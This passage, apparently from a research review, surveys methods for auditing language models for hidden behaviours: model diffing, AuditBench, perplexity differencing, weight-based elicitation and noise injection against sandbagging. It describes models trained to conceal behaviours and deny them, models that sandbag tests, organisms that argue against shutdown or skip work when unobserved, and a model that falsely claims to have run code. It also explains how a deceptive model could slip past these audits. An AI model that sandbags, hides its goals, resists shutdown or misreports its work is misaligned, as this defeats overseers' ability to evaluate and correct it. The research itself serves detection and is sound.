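A cheaper alternative is to ask both models the same questions and have a language model describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version of this:

1. Collect one answer from each model to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
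3. Group similar differences and summarise each group in one sentence, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".
4. Check each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts.

The team compared this with a method that passes the answers through a separate model and counts interpreted features in its activations. The two performed about equally well overall, but the language model's descriptions were more general and easier to understand. The team did not compare either method with amplification, Diff Mining or the Activation Difference Lens.

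Comparing answers worked well for a model with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky financial advice. In 3.4% of the new pairs, only one answer gave unethical or dangerous advice, and it was always the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Comparing answers from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed an undocumented increase in the use of tables, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

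The method failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption showed when the model was asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear. The team sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts and still found no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. No method that relies only on answers could have found the assumption with these prompts.

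Kempf and colleagues also tried log-probabilities. They passed one model's answers through both models, looked for positions where the two confidently disagreed about the next token, and then sampled short continuations from each model. This revealed mostly trivial differences between the Gemini models, such as whether a heading used hash signs or bold text. They suspect that more abstract differences are hard to find with token-level methods.

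Their way of measuring disagreement may be part of the reason. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares distributions p and q as follows:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Each token is weighted by its probability. If a token's probability rises from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, it adds only about 0.00005 to the total. But its logit has risen by about 4.6, which could easily put it near the top of Diff Mining's list. The team also had only the 20 most likely tokens from each model, so they could not have seen such a change.

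### What each method can see

The methods differ in the access they need and in the kinds of change they are likely to reveal:

| Method | Access to both models | Likely to reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit diff amplification | Logits during generation | Whole answers that fine-tuning made more likely, even if still very rare | Very faint changes, and flaws the old model already had |
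| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary on chosen text | Subjects whose words became more likely, even if they never appear in answers | Behaviour with no typical vocabulary |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | The subject and style of narrow fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on varied data |
| Comparing answers | Sampled text | Broad habits, described in ordinary language | Anything the prompts do not bring out |

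For most commercial models, an outside examiner can only compare answers. The other methods are mainly for developers and people studying open-weight models, if the earlier version is also available. That version may not need to be the exact predecessor, since the Activation Difference Lens worked about as well when Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before any chat training.

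A developer could use several of these methods in sequence. Diff Mining might suggest a subject, such as recipes, and the developer could then write prompts about it, amplify the answers and have a language model describe what is unusual. This would work less well for a model that had learned to leave subtle bugs in one customer's code, because no particular word would have to become more likely. The model that assumes its user is a woman would be a useful intermediate test, since words like "dress" might become more likely on ordinary text even when the model's answers don't reveal the assumption. AuditBench, a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, makes broader tests possible.

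## Do output statistics find hidden behaviours that other audits miss?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which lets researchers compare auditing tools on the same targets. Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research.

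The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour.

At this stage, many models confessed when asked. In the original release, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 51% of test prompts for document-trained models and 9% for transcript-trained ones. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught models to imitate answers from which another model had removed any admission. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) used such answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. KTO reduced confessions more, to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining the two types of training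 data with the two methods gives four groups of 14 models.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then audits each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. The team ran 16 audits for each pairing of model and tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
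|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion: the model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling: the model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The automated tools use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts and return all the results at once. Without these tools, the investigator used the same techniques poorly, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. With automated user sampling, the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14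 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained version, both with SFT. It rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped.

The white-box results depended on how the team had trained the models. On document-trained models with SFT, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with SFT, it stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. Some tools created false leads. For example, honesty steering, which shifts activations in a direction linked to honesty, often made models claim misalignment they didn't have.

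### Perplexity differencing

None of the original AuditBench tools was an output-level statistic. Mohammad Abu Baker, Luca Baroni and Daniel Wilhelm added one in 2026 with perplexity differencing:

1. Take about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from ordinary web pages, computer code or other general text.
2. Have the suspect model continue each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The opening can stand alone as raw text or serve as the start of the model's reply to "Tell me anything."
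3. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the suspect model and under a reference model.
4. Rank the completions by how much higher the reference model's perplexity is, and read the top 10 or 100.

Suppose a suspect model has a hidden habit of promoting itself. It continues one opening with a recipe, which has a perplexity of 2 under the suspect model and 2.5 under the reference model. It continues another with praise for PRISM-4, which has a perplexity of 3 under the suspect model and 30 under the reference. The gaps are 0.5 for the recipe and 27 for the praise, so ranking by gap puts the praise at the top of the list and the recipe at the bottom.

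Diff Mining produces a list of tokens, and logit diff amplification produces text from altered probabilities. Here the investigator reads whole sentences that the suspect model generated from its own unaltered probabilities, so the model can certainly produce them.

The AuditBench investigator had an average success rate of 73% when it was given a tool that returned the top-ranked completions. The set-up follows the original benchmark, with this tool added to chat and success averaged over the same behaviours. The previous best was 58.0%, but the exact lead is less certain because it depends on both teams having used the same language model as the investigator and the same version of the KTO models. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain the KTO models and repeat all their experiments after finding that some of the models wrote the user's replies as well as their own. On average, 11.2% of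 the KTO training pairs had contained a user's message by mistake.

If the figures are comparable, perplexity differencing beat automated text completion on the harder, transcript-trained models as well as the easier, document-trained ones. It scored almost perfectly on document-trained models, where text completion reached 86.6% on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Text completion averaged 58.0% overall, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Perplexity differencing must have averaged at least 46% on them, even if it never failed on the others.

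The method did nearly as well when the reference model was OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which comes from a different family than the suspect model and is a tenth of its size. The planted behaviour still stood out from the ordinary differences between the two families. This matters because outside auditors often can't get the version of a model from before fine-tuning. They would still need the suspect model's log-probabilities and a way to choose how its answers begin.

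The developers also ran the method on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, including backdoored models, models with false beliefs and models with emergent misalignment. For the vast majority, some of the top-ranked completions revealed the planted behaviour. If a backdoor made a model repeat an exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though the openings did not contain the trigger. Models with emergent misalignment produced harmful statements on subjects absent from their fine-tuning data, and these were concentrated near the top of the list, so the completions were not all memorised training text. But the developers knew what each model was hiding when they searched the lists, which made this an easier test than AuditBench.

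There is a little evidence that the method can reveal behaviours that nobody planted. When the developers compared the chat version of Qwen3 4B with its base model, many of the top completions discussed Chinese law, regulations or politics. In one, the model declined to discuss a subject because it was illegal in China and suggested healthier topics. The developers did not see this pattern in the other Qwen models they tried.

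### SVD rank truncation and adversarial decoding

Another approach to AuditBench starts from the weights. Fine-tuning adds a matrix of changes, ΔW, to each weight matrix it trains. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits these changes into a sum of simple patterns, in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, and each product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank one. SVD rank truncation keeps only the first pattern and discards the rest:

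truncated weights = original weights + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The hope is that the strongest pattern reflects the planted behaviour and the weaker ones reflect the training not to confess. One pattern does dominate the changes in many of the AuditBench models. But there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly, and nobody has confirmed that it does.

In the first test, each truncated model answered 15 prompts asking for a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. It was right for 85% to 98% of document-trained models and 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original benchmark's, because the investigator was a different model and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The gap between the two groups makes sense, because undoing the training against confession can at best restore the earlier model, and transcript-trained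 models seldom confessed even before that training. The method did worst on behaviours that depend on context, such as adding exploitable flaws to code that calculates rewards. On the model with 52 planted beliefs, keeping one pattern revealed none of them, and keeping three patterns revealed three beliefs.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation on AuditBench without editing the weights. The method works much like Goodfire's logit diff amplification. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original model as the reference. Apparently the training had made the revealing tokens improbable without erasing them. Access to the weights therefore gave no clear advantage over access to the logits, at least on these models.

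### Behaviours that perplexity differencing missed

The UK AI Security Institute built several models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one called Oak, which did badly on hacking challenges when its tools came in the usual format. Oak also overused double negatives, a harmless habit the institute had added to distract auditors. Perplexity differencing revealed no sandbagging in any of the institute's models, and in one case it found only the double negatives.

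This is to be expected. The institute had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers look like ordinary wrong answers, and a reference model should not assign them unusually low probability. A model given a random web page also has no test on which to underperform.

Perplexity differencing also failed on the model that assumes its user is a woman, as a simple comparison of answers had. None of the model's top 100 completions clearly showed the assumption, and only a few of the top 200 did. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had mixed about 500 relevant training examples with ten times as much unrelated chat to avoid leaving artificial traces. In their tests, prefilling and white-box tools helped an AI auditor work out the user's gender. But that auditor knew the model had learned a gender and only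 had to choose between two answers, whereas someone using perplexity differencing would first have to discover that gender was relevant.

The result was harder to interpret for the model that had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. Its completions mentioned cats no more often than usual, but in one configuration the top-ranked completion described Qwen as a model whose writing reflects the personality of cats. An auditor might have noticed this or dismissed it as a fluke.

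### Do these models hide anything?

The main objection to the perplexity differencing results, raised in the paper itself, is that most current model organisms leak. They show their planted behaviour in contexts where it should not appear. If a supposedly secret behaviour comes out after three tokens of an unrelated web page, the model isn't a good stand-in for one that is really hiding something.

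Separate evidence supports this. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, studied 20 models that had learned false facts from invented documents. They gave each model an empty prompt or a single word, such as "The", and amplified the difference between its log-probabilities and those of the original model as it generated text. To keep the text sensible, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. A language model read 50 of these texts and described what the finetuned model had learned. For 16 of the 20 models, the description contained enough exact details, such as names and numbers, to earn an average grade of at least 4 out of 5. Descriptions based on the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42.

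The texts also repeatedly mentioned a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model and a materials chemist in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects. The models were not supposed to learn about her, so her appearance suggests that the method was largely recovering the documents themselves.

AuditBench has the same problem. Smaller, document-trained Qwen versions of its models wrote 18,584 texts without instructions that mentioned PRISM-4. Of these texts, 15.2% referred to PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 texts with such references, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. The main experiments used the Llama versions, but those were trained on the same documents.

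A strategically deceptive model would probably be different, because its developer would not have trained it on thousands of documents about its secret aims, and it would have no reason to mention them in unrelated text, such as a recipe. If it misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity, random openings won't provide one, so it could pass the audit without recognising it.

The 73% success rate on AuditBench shows that perplexity differencing is a good first check for narrow fine-tuning, for example on a model that a stranger has uploaded to the internet. It does not mean that the method has a 73% chance of catching a deceptive model. An auditor can investigate any suspicious completions, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

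Leakage also makes it harder to say which kind of tool is best. On the document-trained half of AuditBench, several quite different methods now succeed more than 80% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes one of them, an improved form of honesty steering, which is a white-box tool. It found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in these models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version. The document-trained models therefore provide little evidence that output-level statistics find things other audits miss. The transcript-trained models provide more evidence, but the comparison there is with the first versions of the other tools.

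### What would a fairer test need?

The developers of perplexity differencing suggest requiring model organisms of hidden behaviour to resist their method. This would remove the leakiest models, but the remaining ones would be useless for judging perplexity differencing, because it would fail on them by design. Testing it fairly requires another way to control leakage.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often in the right context. In other contexts, the quirk appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average.

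Even with these controls, the success of white-box tools varied widely with the training method. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% for new models that had learned the quirk by imitating the first models' answers. Perhaps these answers contained fewer of the oddities found in data written specially to teach a quirk. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably help hide the quirks. In eight comparisons, the oracles became less accurate in two, more accurate in two and stayed about the same in four. The experiment did not include perplexity differencing or adversarial decoding, so the imitation-trained models would be a good next test for both.

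Artificial training can also make a model harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, analysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens was better at revealing the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The correlation was 0.76. A tool might therefore fail because fine-tuning has damaged the model, not because the model hides its behaviour well. They recommend moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original:

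new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

A q of 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and a smaller q removes some of the planted behaviour to preserve the model's other abilities.

A model also has to show a hidden behaviour for a tool to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 of AuditBench's Qwen models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3 14B did. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak or absent.

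AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. Taylor and colleagues included normal models in their exercise. A team of human auditors had 160 working hours to decide which of five models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and activation probes. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three normal ones, partly because of distractors such as the double negatives. An auditor who found double negatives at the top of a perplexity ranking could easily make the same mistake.

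## Can small changes to a model's weights expose what it withholds?

An auditor who can train a suspect model, rather than only query it, can measure how much training it takes to bring out a behaviour. A small change to the weights should be enough to reveal a behaviour the model already has but conceals. Learning the behaviour from scratch should take more examples, training steps or adjustable weights. Two models that answer every test question alike might therefore react differently to the same short round of fine-tuning.

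### Password-locked models

To test this idea, researchers need models whose hidden skills they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For example, without the password, one version of Deepseek 7B imitated the poor code of a model with a billion weights. The team could measure the hidden skill by using the password, then test how much of that skill other methods recovered.

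Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even skills locked with a different password. However, when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model overtook that model but did not regain its full ability. This could be a serious problem for skills that no human can demonstrate.

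These experiments show that hidden skills can return quickly. But a model might also learn a new skill quickly, so concluding that a skill was hidden because it appeared quickly requires a comparison with models that never had it.

### Learning speed as evidence

*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) fine-tuned 36 versions of LLaMA-13B to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, and half chose the harmful one when the scenario implied that they would not be caught. The task was to identify the misbehaving model in each of 324 pairs, using only prompts that both models answered in the same way.

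One strategy was to train both models to choose harmful actions and accuse the one that had learned more after four steps. It was right for 90% of pairs when training changed only a LoRA adapter in a single layer, but for only 63% when training changed all the weights. Guessing would be right half the time, and comparing the models' log-probabilities was right 64% of the time, so learning speed did better than log-probabilities only when training was restricted. The 324 pairs reuse the same 36 models, so the 90% rests on less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

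In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues restricted training much further. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights produced up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands produced 95%. A hundred numbers can hold very little new knowledge, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

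Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it into a statistic based on losses:

excess description length = sum of first losses − number of examples × final loss

The first loss is the model's loss on a training example just before it trains on that example. The final loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on the same 1,000 examples. Both start with a loss of 2.1 per example, and would have looked equally incapable in a test beforehand. Both end with a loss of 0.1. If one model's loss drops to 0.1 after three examples, its excess description length is 3 × (2.1 − 0.1) = 6. If the other's stays at 2.1 for 500 examples and then drops, its excess description length is 500 × (2.1 − 0.1) = 1,000.

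*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The measure needs careful interpretation because the first few examples may only teach the model the expected answer format.

Fast learning can also reflect general ability. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from another model greatly improved reasoning in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, but helped two smaller versions little or made them worse. A fair control for a suspect model should therefore be about as large and capable as the suspect model.

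### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In November 2026, Boyd Kane, Jo Jiao and colleagues adapted these ideas to look for hidden behaviours rather than skills, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The method works as follows:

1. Write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on them, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction of the weights that could be trained, such as 5% of those in a LoRA adapter.
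3. Have another language model score how strongly the suspect's answers to new prompts show the behaviour.
4. Repeat the training with all of those weights, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same for a control model, or for control behaviours that the suspect is not thought to have.

If the suspect model scores 48 after changing 5% of its weights and 80 after changing all of them, the ratio is 0.6. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its ratio is 0.1. Both can learn the behaviour, but the suspect model needs a much smaller change, which suggests it already had the tendency.

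This statistic barely counts as an output-level method. It measures how a model's outputs respond to a change in its weights, but an AI judge scores the answers, so the result is a learning curve rather than a loss. Tracking the loss on new examples would avoid the judge's mistakes, but the loss can fall without a matching change in the model's behaviour. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, the smaller models' losses fell but their reasoning did not improve.

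Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five model organisms made from Qwen3 8B. Each misbehaved in one way when its system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers: endorsing bad reasoning, leaving out risks, doing only part of a task, arguing against being shut down or recommending harmful quick fixes. Each organism had a control, trained on the same prompts, that always behaved well. The team tried ten prompting attacks, either writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to play a character other than an assistant. Under these attacks, the organisms and their controls showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

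After training with 5% of the weights, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The team then removed the controls and trained every organism on all five behaviours. Four of the five learned only their own behaviour almost as well as with full fine-tuning. None learned to leave tasks unfinished, not even the one that already did so in secret. An auditor could have found all five behaviours without any training by putting "nobody will review this" in the system prompt, but would have had to think of that prompt.

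The method also separated seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3 14B, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. For a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The test was fairly easy because the team had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviours. Some of the difference could also come from AuditBench training in general, which ordinary Qwen3 14B had not gone through. Comparing the AuditBench models with one another would help to settle this.

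The most interesting case is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose flaw nobody had planted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Before training, Kane and colleagues' own test prompts produced no false claims. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for both other behaviours. These results match the search, although safety training may make it harder to teach a model to lash out or recommend drugs than to overstate its work. A stronger comparison would use several kinds of false claim, only some of which the model was known to make.

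### Why the fraction matters

If too few weights can change, the training can't alter the answers of either model, and both ratios stay near zero. If too many can change, 100 steps are enough to teach the behaviour from scratch, so the control catches up. Only in between does the control fall clearly behind. The same effect probably explains why learning speed worked in *Poser* with a small adapter but hardly at all with full fine-tuning. The useful range varied between experiments:

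| Suspect | Compared with | Weights trained when the difference was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3 8B organisms | Matched controls | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for unfinished tasks |
| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3 14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B, emotional distress | Two other models of similar size | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, emotional distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fabricated execution | Anger, recommending drugs | 5–10% |

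An auditor can't know the right fraction beforehand and has to try several, which makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Each run on the 8-billion-weight models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one H100 processor, so checking a single suspicion is practical, but checking a long list on a much larger model would take a lot of compute. An outside auditor would also need a provider whose fine-tuning service can hold a random share of the weights fixed.

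The biggest limitation is that the auditor has to guess the behaviour to write the examples. Nobody knows how close the guess has to be, or how often the method would miss a hidden behaviour or flag a model that has none. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. Even a correct result does not reveal the context that triggers the behaviour, so a developer would still have to find out whether real users could encounter it.

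### Sandbagging and noise injection

If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a test of hacking skills, its developer could release it with too few safeguards. Since the skills are still in the weights, researchers have tried to recover them by changing the weights in ways that require no examples.

The simplest is noise injection, which Tice and colleagues introduced in 2024 and published as *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. An examiner adds random numbers to the model's weights, increases their size step by step and repeats the test each time. An ordinary model should get steadily worse. A sandbagging model may get better at first, if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform before it damages the skill itself. The loss kernel also comes from disturbed weights, but it records which losses move together, whereas noise injection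 looks for a rise in the score. The usual measure is:

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

In one setting, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, which was underperforming without being told to. However, noise can also appear to improve performance without restoring any ability. A model that deliberately answers four-option questions wrongly can score below the 25% expected from guessing, and noise that merely scrambles its answers will raise the score towards 25%. Taking the best of several results also tends to put the ratio a little above 1 by chance, even for an honest model.

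*Poser* included a similar test that added noise to the activations instead of the weights. In 98% of pairs, the model whose answers shifted more towards harmful actions was the misbehaving one, which made this test more accurate than the one based on learning speed.

### The sandbagging auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game was a harder test of these methods. The sandbagging models included Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, and Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks unless its prompt began with a password. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a model with 8 billion weights. Yew, one of the three normal models, was a copy of that smaller model with extra layers that did nothing.

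After the auditors did poorly without training access, Taylor and colleagues gave them another 80 working hours and let them fine-tune the models. The auditors usually trained a model repeatedly on one transcript of a Claude model solving a task, then checked whether its score on similar tasks rose. The table gives the auditors' stated probability that each model was sandbagging. These figures are probably exaggerated, because to win, the auditors had to give at least 90% for the sandbagging models and at most 50% for the normal ones.

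| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

Fine-tuning exposed Cedar's sandbagging, as a single demonstration raised its scores above the level it reached with the password, and training on one task improved its scores on others. The auditors missed Oak's sandbagging because they had no time to train it on hacking challenges. They trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and became less suspicious. Oak's result suggests that an auditor has to train a model on the specific task where it sandbags, whereas unlocking one skill in the password-locked models of 2024 tended to unlock the rest.

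After the game, the researchers found that one solved hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but Oak's password raised it by only 13. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much a model was holding back. Normal models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. The demonstration had taught them to win rather than elicited an ability they already had, and the auditors could not tell which had happened from the score alone.

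The researchers tried noise injection only after the game, when they knew the answers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to classify a model. In models that had only been told to sandbag, they had typically seen ratios of about 2. Training a model to imitate a weaker one, which also defeated perplexity differencing, apparently leaves less for noise to disrupt.

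Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging, by fine-tuning the model on correct demonstrations of each test, rather than on detecting it. This makes sense for judging what a model could do in the wrong hands, since the developer can use the higher score whatever caused the improvement. But fine-tuning this way doesn't reveal whether the model was being deceptive.

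### Results from 2026

In later tests, fine-tuning outperformed noise injection even more clearly. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested both methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill, and noise injection failed on every model.

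A white-box method did as well as fine-tuning, recovering 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. It moves the model's activations along a line from their typical position when the model is locked to their typical position when it is unlocked. In the model that Le and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. This might explain why noise fails, since small random changes are unlikely to push the activations that far in one particular direction. The white-box method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which an auditor may not have, whereas fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) had also found fine-tuning the most effective of the methods they compared, but had judged an earlier form of activation steering ineffective.

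If nobody can write a correct demonstration, a developer can use reinforcement learning and reward good answers when they appear. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered locked skills this way. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that a model could fail so consistently that there would be nothing to reward, or perform well only when it detected that it was being trained. Password-locked models do neither, so they may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues have since trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities while resisting both prompting and some kinds of further training (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). These models should be a harder test.

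## Can log-probabilities measure behaviour too rare to observe?

If a model behaves well in all of n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Suppose each trial fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail in 10,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without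 a failure.

Log-probabilities seem to let an examiner measure behaviour too rare to observe in samples. If a model gives an answer a log-probability of −20.7, the answer's probability is e^−20.7, or about one in a billion. An examiner can calculate this by running the model over the text once, whereas it would take about 3 billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer. Logit diff amplification might make the answer appear sooner, but it would not measure how rare the answer is.

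However, even an ordinary answer can have a probability of one in a billion. A ten-token answer has roughly this probability if each token has a probability of one in eight. A model can admit to a lie in a huge number of wordings, and if ten million of them each had a probability of one in a billion, it would admit to the lie 1% of the time. The probability of a single wording is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the wordings, since even GPT-2's small vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

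The score also applies to only one prompt. A behaviour may be almost impossible after most prompts and common after a few, so the overall risk depends on what users ask.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the total without listing every wording. The examiner samples answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the exaggeration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model gives to it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then:

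P(harm) = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

The last sum is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x) over answers drawn from the second model. So the examiner gives each harmful answer a weight of p(x) / q(x), counts the others as zero and takes the average.

Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the second model are harmful, and that each is 20,000 times as likely under the second model as under the original. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.00005, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 100 × 0.00005 / 500, or one in 100,000. At that rate, it would take about 300,000 answers from the original model to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

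The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every harmful answer the original can. But if it rarely produces one of the original's more common harmful answers, most estimates will miss that answer and be too low, while a few will be far too high. A good second model makes all the harmful answers more likely by about the same factor.

### Searching inputs or extrapolating from activations

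In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They focused on probabilities too small to estimate by random sampling. In their experiments, the behaviour was choosing one particular token. The model always chose the token with the highest logit, so only the input was random.

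"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. Running each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) provided reference values for target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The values for the rarest tokens are rough, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 2^16 inputs (65,536), too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

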